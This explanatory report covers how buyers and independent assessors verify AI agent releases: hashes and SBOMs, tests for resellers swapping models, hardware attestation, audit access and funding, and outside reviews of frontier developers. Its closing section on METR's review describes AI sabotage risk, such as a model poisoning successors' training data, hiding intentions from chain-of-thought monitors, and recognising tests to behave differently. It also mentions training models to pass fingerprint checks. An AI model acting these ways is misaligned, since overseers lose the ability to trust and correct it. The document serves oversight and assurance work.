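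These general elements apply to AI software too, but CISA added none specifically for AI. They also allow an author to leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include weights and an agent's standing instructions. A vendor could therefore follow the general elements and omit the two parts that most affect the agent's behaviour. A buyer should also ask for the G7 elements and a hash of the standing instructions, since neither document has an element for those instructions.

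Two file formats carry most SBOMs, SPDX and CycloneDX, and both have fields for models. The table shows where the G7 information would go.

| Information | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` |
| Version | `packageVersion` | `version` |
| Timestamp | `builtTime` and `releaseTime`, as separate fields | Date in `releaseNotes` |
| Lineage | `descendantOf` relationship | `pedigree` |
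| Links to other documents | `externalRef` | `externalReferences` |

CycloneDX also has a section called `declarations`, where a supplier can record claims, the evidence for them and the assessor who examined it. The format could therefore hold a full release claim today, although neither set of minimum elements includes one.

### Linking a release statement to the list

A vendor doesn't have to wait for the G7 to add an element. It can write its release claim in the checkable form described earlier, add the hashes of the agent's files, the filter, the standing instructions, the test report and the SBOM, and sign the result. It can then put the web address of this signed statement in the external references element of the G7's models cluster.

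Only one of the two files, the SBOM or the statement, can contain the other's hash. If each contained the other's, the vendor could never finish either file, because adding a hash to one would change the hash needed in the other. The simplest arrangement is for the statement to contain the SBOM's hash and the SBOM to contain only the statement's address. The vendor can also use that address to announce that an approval has lapsed.

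In-toto's attestation format suits this job because each attestation has a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a body, which can hold any kind of claim about them. The vendor would list the agent's files as the subject and put the threshold, settings, permitted uses, approver and expiry date in the body.

With these documents, the buyer's technicians can check in a few minutes that their files match the statement, that the vendor signed it and that the approval hasn't expired. They can also compare the permitted settings with their own. One entry, the laboratory's model, has no hash.

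### Version names for hosted models

The usual substitute for a hash is *version pinning*. A laboratory may offer a general name that always leads to its newest model, as well as dated names that each lead to one fixed version. A vendor that pins a dated version keeps the same model until the laboratory retires it. If the vendor uses the general name instead, it gets improvements automatically, but its release claim can stop being true at any time.

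Pinning takes almost no effort and prevents most accidental changes, so a buyer should be reluctant to accept an agent without it. But the buyer still has only the laboratory's word that the pinned name refers to the same model. A laboratory may also keep the weights fixed but change the filters around the model, its hidden instructions or its numerical precision. The buyer should find out which of these the laboratory promises to hold constant.

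The general SBOM model works poorly here too. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for each change might overwhelm both the companies that send SBOMs and those that receive them.

### Testing for a swapped model

Some customers buy through a reseller instead of directly from the laboratory. A reseller can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers and examined three of them closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

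The researchers also compared 24 of the resellers' models with "fingerprints" of the official ones, which are typical patterns in a model's answers to chosen questions. Eleven failed. This figure needs some caution because the fingerprinting method, LLMmap, can also fail honest services. In a separate comparison, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, found that their version of LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine models. The fall in the medical scores is stronger evidence of a mismatch, although it doesn't show which model answered. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and don't extend their results to the other 14 resellers.

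The obvious tests don't work well. A customer could ask the model what it is, but a reseller can instruct a cheap model to give the expensive model's name. A customer could also run a copy of the model and compare answers word for word. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two openly available models, using settings that should always select the most likely next word. Across 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. A useful test has to detect a different model without flagging the variation that occurs when the same model runs on different systems.

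**Obscure facts.** Fang and colleagues do this with questions such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. They use questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. Almost every model gives the correct boiling point of water, and if a question is too obscure, the same model's answer changes each time.

The tester first puts a few hundred questions to the official service, stores the answers, and asks the same questions again to see how often the answers differ. From this, the tester calculates a cautious upper limit for normal variation. The tester then puts the questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches with the stored answers. The reseller fails if there are more mismatches than normal variation could plausibly explain.

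In tests on 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 swaps for a model in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, or in 28 more such checks in September 2026, though zero in 44 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one check cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready. On six real reselling platforms, 7 of 28 models failed, six of them sold as versions of Claude. One platform's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" gave mismatched answers 43.8% of the time, against 1.3% for the official model.

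The test can also be run through an agent. The researchers sent the questions through three coding agents in four set-ups, and all the genuine models behind them passed. They didn't report trying to detect a swapped model this way. An insurance company could run the same test on a claims agent that answers general questions, but it couldn't put the questions to an agent that only accepts insurance claims.

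The method is less sensitive to subtle changes. Suppliers often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The standard test flagged none of nine quantised versions, though a finer comparison of individual answers separated some of them from the original. It is also harder to catch a reseller that substitutes another model for only some requests. With two rounds of questions, the researchers had a 95% chance of detection only if the reseller did this for at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models.

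**Surprising answers.** Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial swaps. It needs the model's weights, so it suits openly available models that many companies host. The tester sends 200 ordinary requests and uses a local copy of the model to calculate how surprising each word of the answers is. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation of the surprise

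An honest host may use a different temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words, and this shifts all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and fails the host if there are more of them than honest settings would produce. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

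The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary, honest services. When one request in ten went to another model, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. A check cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The test almost completely failed in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of them swapped, the test caught the substitution only 7% of the time. This gap matters to buyers because an older release is a natural substitute and may have failed the tests that the new one passed. The 26 honest services also exclude hosts with unusual arrangements. One host that openly added its own instructions was flagged between 79% and 99% of the time, though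 a buyer might well want to know about those instructions.

Both tests rely on the host not trying very hard to beat them. According to Fang and colleagues, someone can use a method called GhostPrint to train a cheaper model to pass fingerprint checks. A host that recognises the test questions can also send just those to the genuine model. A failed test is therefore a good reason to ask the host for an explanation, but a pass is weaker evidence that the host is running the genuine model.

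Most vendors may benefit more from using these methods to watch for changes at the laboratory itself. The vendor can store a model's answers to obscure questions on the day of the release test and ask the same questions every week. Fang and colleagues returned to 11 models about six months after their first measurements, and ten still matched. Answers from the eleventh, GLM-5, differed from the stored ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%, although the model's name had not changed. The check can't show why the answers changed, but it gives the vendor a reason to contact the laboratory before customers notice.

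### Hardware-backed proof

Statistics would be unnecessary if the laboratory's computers could prove which model they were running. Some processors come close by using a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights it loads into this area, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one the laboratory has published. The laboratory can keep the weights secret.

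Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slows a small language model, with 8 billion weights, running on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at a time, total output fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 word-pieces per second, and the wait for the first word rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The lost output would matter little to a busy service, but a leading model runs on many processors at once, and the experiment doesn't show how much protecting all of them would slow it.

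The proof also requires the customer to trust the manufacturer's keys and designs instead of the laboratory's word. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, but this is still a serious weakness because the company that might cheat often owns the machine.

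The larger obstacle is that laboratories have to offer such proofs. They must publish hashes of their models and let outsiders inspect the software around them, or the customer will have nothing to compare. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected H100 processors for a joint evaluation, but the trial covered only small systems that no customer was using. If the claims-handling vendor could get such a proof, it could put a hash in the empty entry. The proof would only identify the model, so the vendor would still need evidence that the model was fit for use.

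### When a change voids the evidence

Even after a buyer has matched every component to the vendor's evidence, the match holds only until something changes, and a hosted model could change the next day.

For the most capable models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with this in Measure 7.6. A company that has signed the EU Code must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The Measure gives five examples:

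- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has occurred.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
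- New findings suggest that the original tests or risk assessment were materially wrong.

In the last two cases, the evidence can fail even though the model hasn't changed. A better testing method might reveal abilities the first testers missed.

If a company deliberately changes a model and the change triggers an update, it must finish a full new risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed model on the market. If something else triggers the update, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, for instance because the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Each update needs a changelog, as does each revision of the Framework.

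The word "materially" is the weak point because it leaves the first judgement to the company. It also refers to large-scale risks, not to a customer's business. A model update might not affect whether the model can help someone build a weapon, but still make it misread handwritten dates on insurance forms. The updated report, like the original, may never reach the vendor.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more automatic rule for outside auditors' conclusions. Auditors should list each conclusion's *validity conditions*, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and define in advance what counts as a material change. If a condition fails, the conclusion is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. They also suggest that an annual or half-yearly review may be enough for a company's management, but that a new release should trigger its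 own review and software should continuously monitor settings and behaviour.

This would stop a supplier from showing customers a favourable report long after it stopped applying. The difficulty is deciding which changes should cancel an approval. If every small correction does, the supplier will spend its time on retests and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. If only major changes count, a series of small ones could add up to a very different agent that still has its approval. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate. A fixed schedule is simpler. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, calls for retesting every quarter, but a model can change the day after a test.

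### When the laboratory updates its model

In January, the laboratory that hosts the claims-handling agent's model improves the model but keeps the same version name. Nothing changes on the insurance company's servers. The agent is still version 4.2, every hash still matches, and the vendor's signature is still valid. But the vendor approved version 4.2 on condition that the hosted model stayed the same, so the approval lapses when the laboratory changes the model.

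The vendor's contract should require the laboratory to announce such changes in advance, because the EU Code doesn't. The vendor's weekly set of obscure questions may catch an unannounced change, but it could miss a small one. The insurance company has its own evidence, because its staff check every refusal the agent proposes. If they start overruling the agent more often, they should tell the vendor.

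On the day the vendor finds out, it should tell its customers that the approval has lapsed and put a notice at the address in the SBOM. The insurance company might then have a person confirm every proposal, including payments, or go back to processing claims by hand. If the laboratory still offers the old model under another name, the vendor can switch to it, provided it can establish that the model is the same.

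Much of the vendor's evidence is still valid. The October test still describes the agent as it was then, and the records of who approved it are still accurate. The payment filter hasn't changed, although the vendor has to check that it still works with the new model. But the vendor has lost its reason to believe that the agent running today makes serious errors on fewer than 0.1% of insurance claims.

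The vendor can get this back with fairly little work by rerunning the 2,000 test cases and comparing the new proposals with the old ones. If 1,940 are identical, their existing scores still apply, and the experts only have to examine the other 60. Suppose they find three new serious errors, and the one from October is still there. The agent now has four serious errors in 2,000 cases, a rate of 0.2%, and the vendor can't approve it. If they find no new ones, the agent still has one serious error and the same thin margin of safety.

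If the agent fails, the vendor might adjust it until it passes. The vendor would then need to test it on new cases, because an agent tuned on these 2,000 will do better on them than on next month's insurance claims. When the agent passes that test, the vendor releases it as version 4.3, with a new SBOM and a new signed statement. The new version number lets the buyer see which evidence applies to the agent it is now running, even if the vendor's own code has not changed.

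## How independent assessors examine a supplier's evidence

An assessor has to examine the vendor's records to check whether version 4.2 of the claims-handling agent made only one serious error in 2,000 cases, because hashes and signatures can't show this.

Suppose two customers ask for an outside opinion and the vendor hires an assessor. The assessor roughly follows the process that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier laboratories, but on a much smaller scale.

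### An examination from start to finish

The assessor and the vendor first agree in writing which claim the assessor will examine and what evidence would be enough. The claim is the vendor's own table, with its version, threshold, test set and settings. The assessor decides to accept the result only if his insurance specialists find no serious error that the vendor missed, because a second error would bring the rate to 0.1% and the vendor claims a lower rate. He writes this criterion down before he sees any results, for the same reason that the vendor had to fix its threshold before the test.

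Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to be free to widen the examination if they find something unexpected. Otherwise a company can pass a narrow review even though its worst problem is outside the agreed scope.

Next, the assessor asks for access to the test cases, the agent's proposals, the scoring sheets, a working copy of the agent and the logs of every test run since 1 September. The files contain policyholders' personal details, so the vendor may insist that he read them at its office or on a laptop it controls. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms" to look at each other's secrets. The assessor should keep any new test cases of his own where the vendor can't see them. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

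The assessor then traces the reported figure back through the scoring sheets to the agent's actual proposals. He also checks the logs against the report. If the logs show three complete test runs in October and the report describes one, he needs to know what happened in the other two.

Rescoring a random sample would save time, but it is a poor way to check for rare errors. If the specialists rescored 300 of the 2,000 cases and agreed with the vendor every time, the vendor could still have missed as many as 18 serious errors in the rest, at 95% confidence. With 18 missed errors, the true rate would be more than nine times the limit. Because these insurance claims are closed, software can list every case in which the agent refused a claim that the insurer paid, or proposed an amount more than $500 away from the final settlement. If there are 45 of these, the specialists can read them all.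 They should still sample the remaining cases, because the insurer's staff may have made the same mistake as the agent.

The assessor can also rerun the vendor's test with the same cases and settings. If the results match, apart from small differences between runs, the vendor probably reported its test accurately. The assessor can learn more by redesigning the test, for example by using recent insurance claims from an insurer the vendor has never worked with, including blurred photographs, and switching the filter off for some cases to see how much the result depends on it. Some models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, which weakens the evidence from any test.

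Interviews help the assessor find out how people made their decisions. For example, he asks the head of risk what she read before she signed the approval. He separately asks an engineer who can switch off the filter, and when someone last did. Written questions are also useful. In its updated review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR drew on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of its internal review.

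Before publication, the supplier reads a draft and can correct factual mistakes. This makes the report more accurate, but it also lets the supplier argue for gentler conclusions. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the supplier's comments on record and, where appropriate, publishing them. During Anthropic's 2025 pilot, METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times, and METR described the process in an appendix. METR (2026) went further in May, when it published its original review of the February report beside the updated one and explained the differences, so readers could see what the reviewers had thought before the company responded.

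Finally, the assessor writes up what he examined, what he left out and why, and what he concluded and why. His report might read: "I found no serious errors in the October test beyond the one reported. In my own test of 1,000 recent insurance claims, the agent made two serious errors. I did not examine the laboratory's model, and I relied on the vendor's assurance that its logs are complete."

The two new errors amount to a rate of 0.2%, but an agent with a true error rate exactly at the 0.1% limit would make two or more errors in a sample this size about 26% of the time. The assessor has confirmed the vendor's results but not that the agent's true error rate is below the limit, and a customer who read only the first sentence of his conclusion would miss this.

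### A trial of a standard procedure

An experienced assessor could improvise most of these steps, but customers would struggle to compare the reports of two assessors who had improvised differently. Kim and colleagues drafted a standard procedure for AI systems of many kinds and tried it out. The prototype has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix lists who should be involved at each stage of a system's life, and how.
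- An interview protocol contains questions for each of these groups, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects.
- A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage, so that the assessor can grade both the development process and its results.
- A report template, based on business accounting, sets out the findings and recommends improvements.

The researchers applied the prototype to a tool that tags documents at a large private company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the procedure is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation, and can identify problems specific to each system. They concluded that assessors need some flexibility in applying it and that the timing of an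 assessment matters.

The results are encouraging, but the trial was small. The team that wrote the procedure also carried out both assessments, so the trial can't show whether two unconnected assessors would give the same system the same grades. The six experts gave a less detailed outside view of how usable and effective the procedure seemed. Kim and colleagues want larger and longer studies before anyone treats the procedure as fully validated.

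For the claims-handling agent, the interview protocol might be the most valuable part. An assessor hired by the vendor would talk to the vendor's engineers anyway. Under the protocol, the assessor would also interview the insurance company's staff who check the proposed refusals, and policyholders who have had to challenge a refusal.

Kim and colleagues describe this kind of assurance as constructive, in contrast to audits that look for past violations. Suppliers will probably be more open with an assessor who helps them improve. But an assessor who recommends a new filter and examines it the next year is partly judging their own advice, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditing and consulting kept strictly separate.

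### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two assessors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are meant to show how much evidence supports a conclusion. The levels apply to frontier developers, and their costs are loose estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and access | Cost |
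|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Most of what the company tells it | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | That the records it samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Months at least; internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company, some access to the model's inner workings | $1 million or more |
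| 3: high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; all models and training data, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips | Several million dollars a year |

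At level 1, an auditor might report after three weeks of testing that it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a gap between the company's documents and its practice. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a sophisticated fraud could still succeed.

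At level 3, the auditor could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Level 4 applies when the auditor must assume that a well-funded organisation is trying to cheat. The proposal's example is checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor that assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer's overall risk, because the developer may use a more dangerous model internally or keep model weights on poorly protected servers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The claims-handling vendor could cause one by submitting its standard agent for examination while supplying a large customer with a version that has weaker safeguards.

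Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible at the time. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must account for how the company used its computing power, and nobody has an easy way to do this. Level 3 also requires cryptographic records of how a company trained its models and software that continuously monitors for changes. Level 4 adds record-keeping tools with mathematically verified code and requires destroying sample chips to check for tampering.

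Some of the missing requirements are institutional. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that receives their unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the company being examined. According to the proposal, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but both dates are uncertain.

### Rules for letting assessors in

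The access a supplier gives an assessor limits how much assurance the assessor can reach. Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's safety chapter comes closer than any other rule for frontier developers to a general duty to let outsiders test a model. A signatory must arrange for independent external evaluators to test its model for every systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable earlier model, or if an early search for qualified evaluators fails.

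The company selects the evaluators, who must know the subject, be skilled at testing models and keep information secure. It must give them adequate access, information and time. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, and outside evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the company chose those evaluators. If the company used no evaluators, it must justify that. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

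Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy covers reviews of its Risk Reports. When the company introduced this procedure in February 2026, it required outside review only in certain circumstances. Anthropic appoints reviewers who know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They receive the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of the company's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published a report on third-party assessments in 2025. Its guidance doesn't bind members, so each developer and assessor must still agree on selection, access, redaction and publication.

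In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began inviting *embedded assessors*, who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

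OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, a project it outlines in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, on terms it published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms for Apollo Research. The developer chose the assessor in all three arrangements below.

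| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
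| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

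Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but an employee's warning is most valuable when there is no other evidence for it, and readers may then learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

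Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the programme's narrow scope in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

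Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

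In one of the other two projects, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. In the other project, Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. If he is right, Goodfire may do useful research without being the kind of third party a buyer needs.

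Lack of time can limit an assessor as much as secrecy. Mother Jones reports that METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

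Assessors can at least tell readers how much the redacted material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main reason for a finding.

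### Who pays, who chooses and who accredits

In most examinations, the supplier pays the assessor. A contract can guarantee the fee whatever the findings, and Brundage and colleagues treat such a guarantee as a minimum requirement. But the assessor may still hope for repeat business, and even one who charges nothing may depend on the supplier for continued access. For example, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and devices and decides whether to grant further access.

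Some audit rules in other fields treat a client as a potential threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist firm with $6 million in yearly revenue would exceed both limits with a single $1 million examination. Brundage and colleagues suspect AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. They also want to bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they examine, and to require a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. Many of the best-qualified people used to work for the developers and may still own shares, so strict rules could leave too few assessors. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose letting such people do narrow technical work under someone else's leadership, provided they disclose their interests.

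Anthropic has acknowledged the payment problem in its own arrangements. It chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would help most if someone other than the contributing companies chose the assessors, because assessors chosen by a company would still have a reason to please it.

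The developers' power to choose also affects negotiations over publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October. Evaluators with other clients and a strong reputation can hold out for better terms, but a new firm may have to accept what it is offered.

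Standard contracts would make this harder to exploit. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and bans fees that depend on the result. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. A published standard lets readers see where an arrangement falls short, but it doesn't show that the assessor is competent.

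In accreditation, a recognised body checks that an assessor has the skills and procedures for a particular kind of work. Accreditation already exists for bodies that issue management-system certificates, but those certificates concern how an organisation is run, so this accreditation wouldn't show the vendor's customers whether an assessor can judge an error rate. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate programme for frontier AI auditors, with different tiers and specialities.

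### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation works only if someone can revoke it. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and revoke the credentials of auditors whose work was poor. The government would give final approval to its standards.

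The main argument for such a body is that customers can't judge an audit's quality from the finished report. A careful examination and a careless one may both end in "we found no serious problems", and the careless one costs less. Suppliers who only want a favourable report would choose the cheaper auditor, and careful auditors would lose business. An inspector with access to auditors' working papers could see which firms had rescored the cases.

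But the body would need inspectors who understand frontier models, and they would come from the same small community as the auditors and developers. It might also write today's testing methods into standards just as better ones appeared. Placing the body outside government could help it revise its standards quickly, though the industry might also find it easier to influence. Inspectors could begin with basic questions about conduct that don't depend on which testing method is best, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it described and disclosed its clients.

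### The case against compulsory audits

Critics of a legal requirement for audits can point first to cost. A fee of $300,000 is small for a company that spends billions on computers, but it might exceed the claims-handling vendor's annual profit. The developer also has to assign staff to help the auditors and may have to delay a release. A law could limit these costs by applying only to frontier developers, whose models are used in thousands of other products. One good audit could then spare many customers from investigating the same model. Voluntary audits put careful companies at a financial disadvantage, because careless competitors don't pay for them.

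Secrecy is a harder objection, because AI companies fear that embedded assessors could take valuable ideas to a rival. According to the Reuters report, the negotiators discussed having laboratory employees observe the assessors and barring assessors from working at two laboratories at once. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict controls. These precedents are reassuring about leaks, but some precautions would weaken the examination. Employees will speak less freely if a colleague is watching, and a ban on working at two laboratories at once would shrink an already small pool of assessors.

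Even a discreet assessor has to decide what to publish when a trade secret is also evidence about risk. Sending the full report to a smaller group partly solves this problem. For example, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The law could also require that a regulator receive the full report, so that people outside the company's governance would see the whole argument.

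The best argument against a broad mandate may be that the methods aren't ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports third-party work but worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. If a law required auditors to certify that a model was safe in this sense, they would have to present personal judgement as an established result. Cotra would rather the underlying evidence were published, so that other researchers can challenge the reasoning and develop better standards.

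Her objection is much weaker against audits of process and results. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company tested the version it released, reported all its test runs or left its filters on. Lawmakers could require independent checks of these facts now, and ask auditors to publish their reasoning on the wider question of safety without certifying an answer.

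## What outside reviews of model releases have found

Most of the detailed public reviews of frontier developers' risk claims come from METR and concern Anthropic. The record therefore contains many of Anthropic's mistakes and few of its competitors', at least partly because Anthropic let outsiders read its arguments and publish their objections. All of these reviews concern safety claims about catastrophic risks, but METR found the clearest errors in the supporting claims about test results and company procedures.

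### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In summer 2025, Anthropic drafted a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, takes an action, such as poisoning its successors' training data, that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

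For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique and some of the underlying test data. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including that the company hadn't trained the model in a way that hid a dangerous ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

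One of those answers turned out to be doubtful. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but still act on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and published information about the problem when it later released another model.

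METR had to take other answers largely in good faith. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models, although these estimates mattered to its view of what the model could do. To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this is only mildly reassuring because one employee can know about only some of the answers.

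METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had addressed the others. The main remaining disagreement was about simple kinds of misaligned reasoning. METR thought a model might learn to recognise a test, or conceal a motive, without needing to write anything down. It considered this unlikely to matter for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited.

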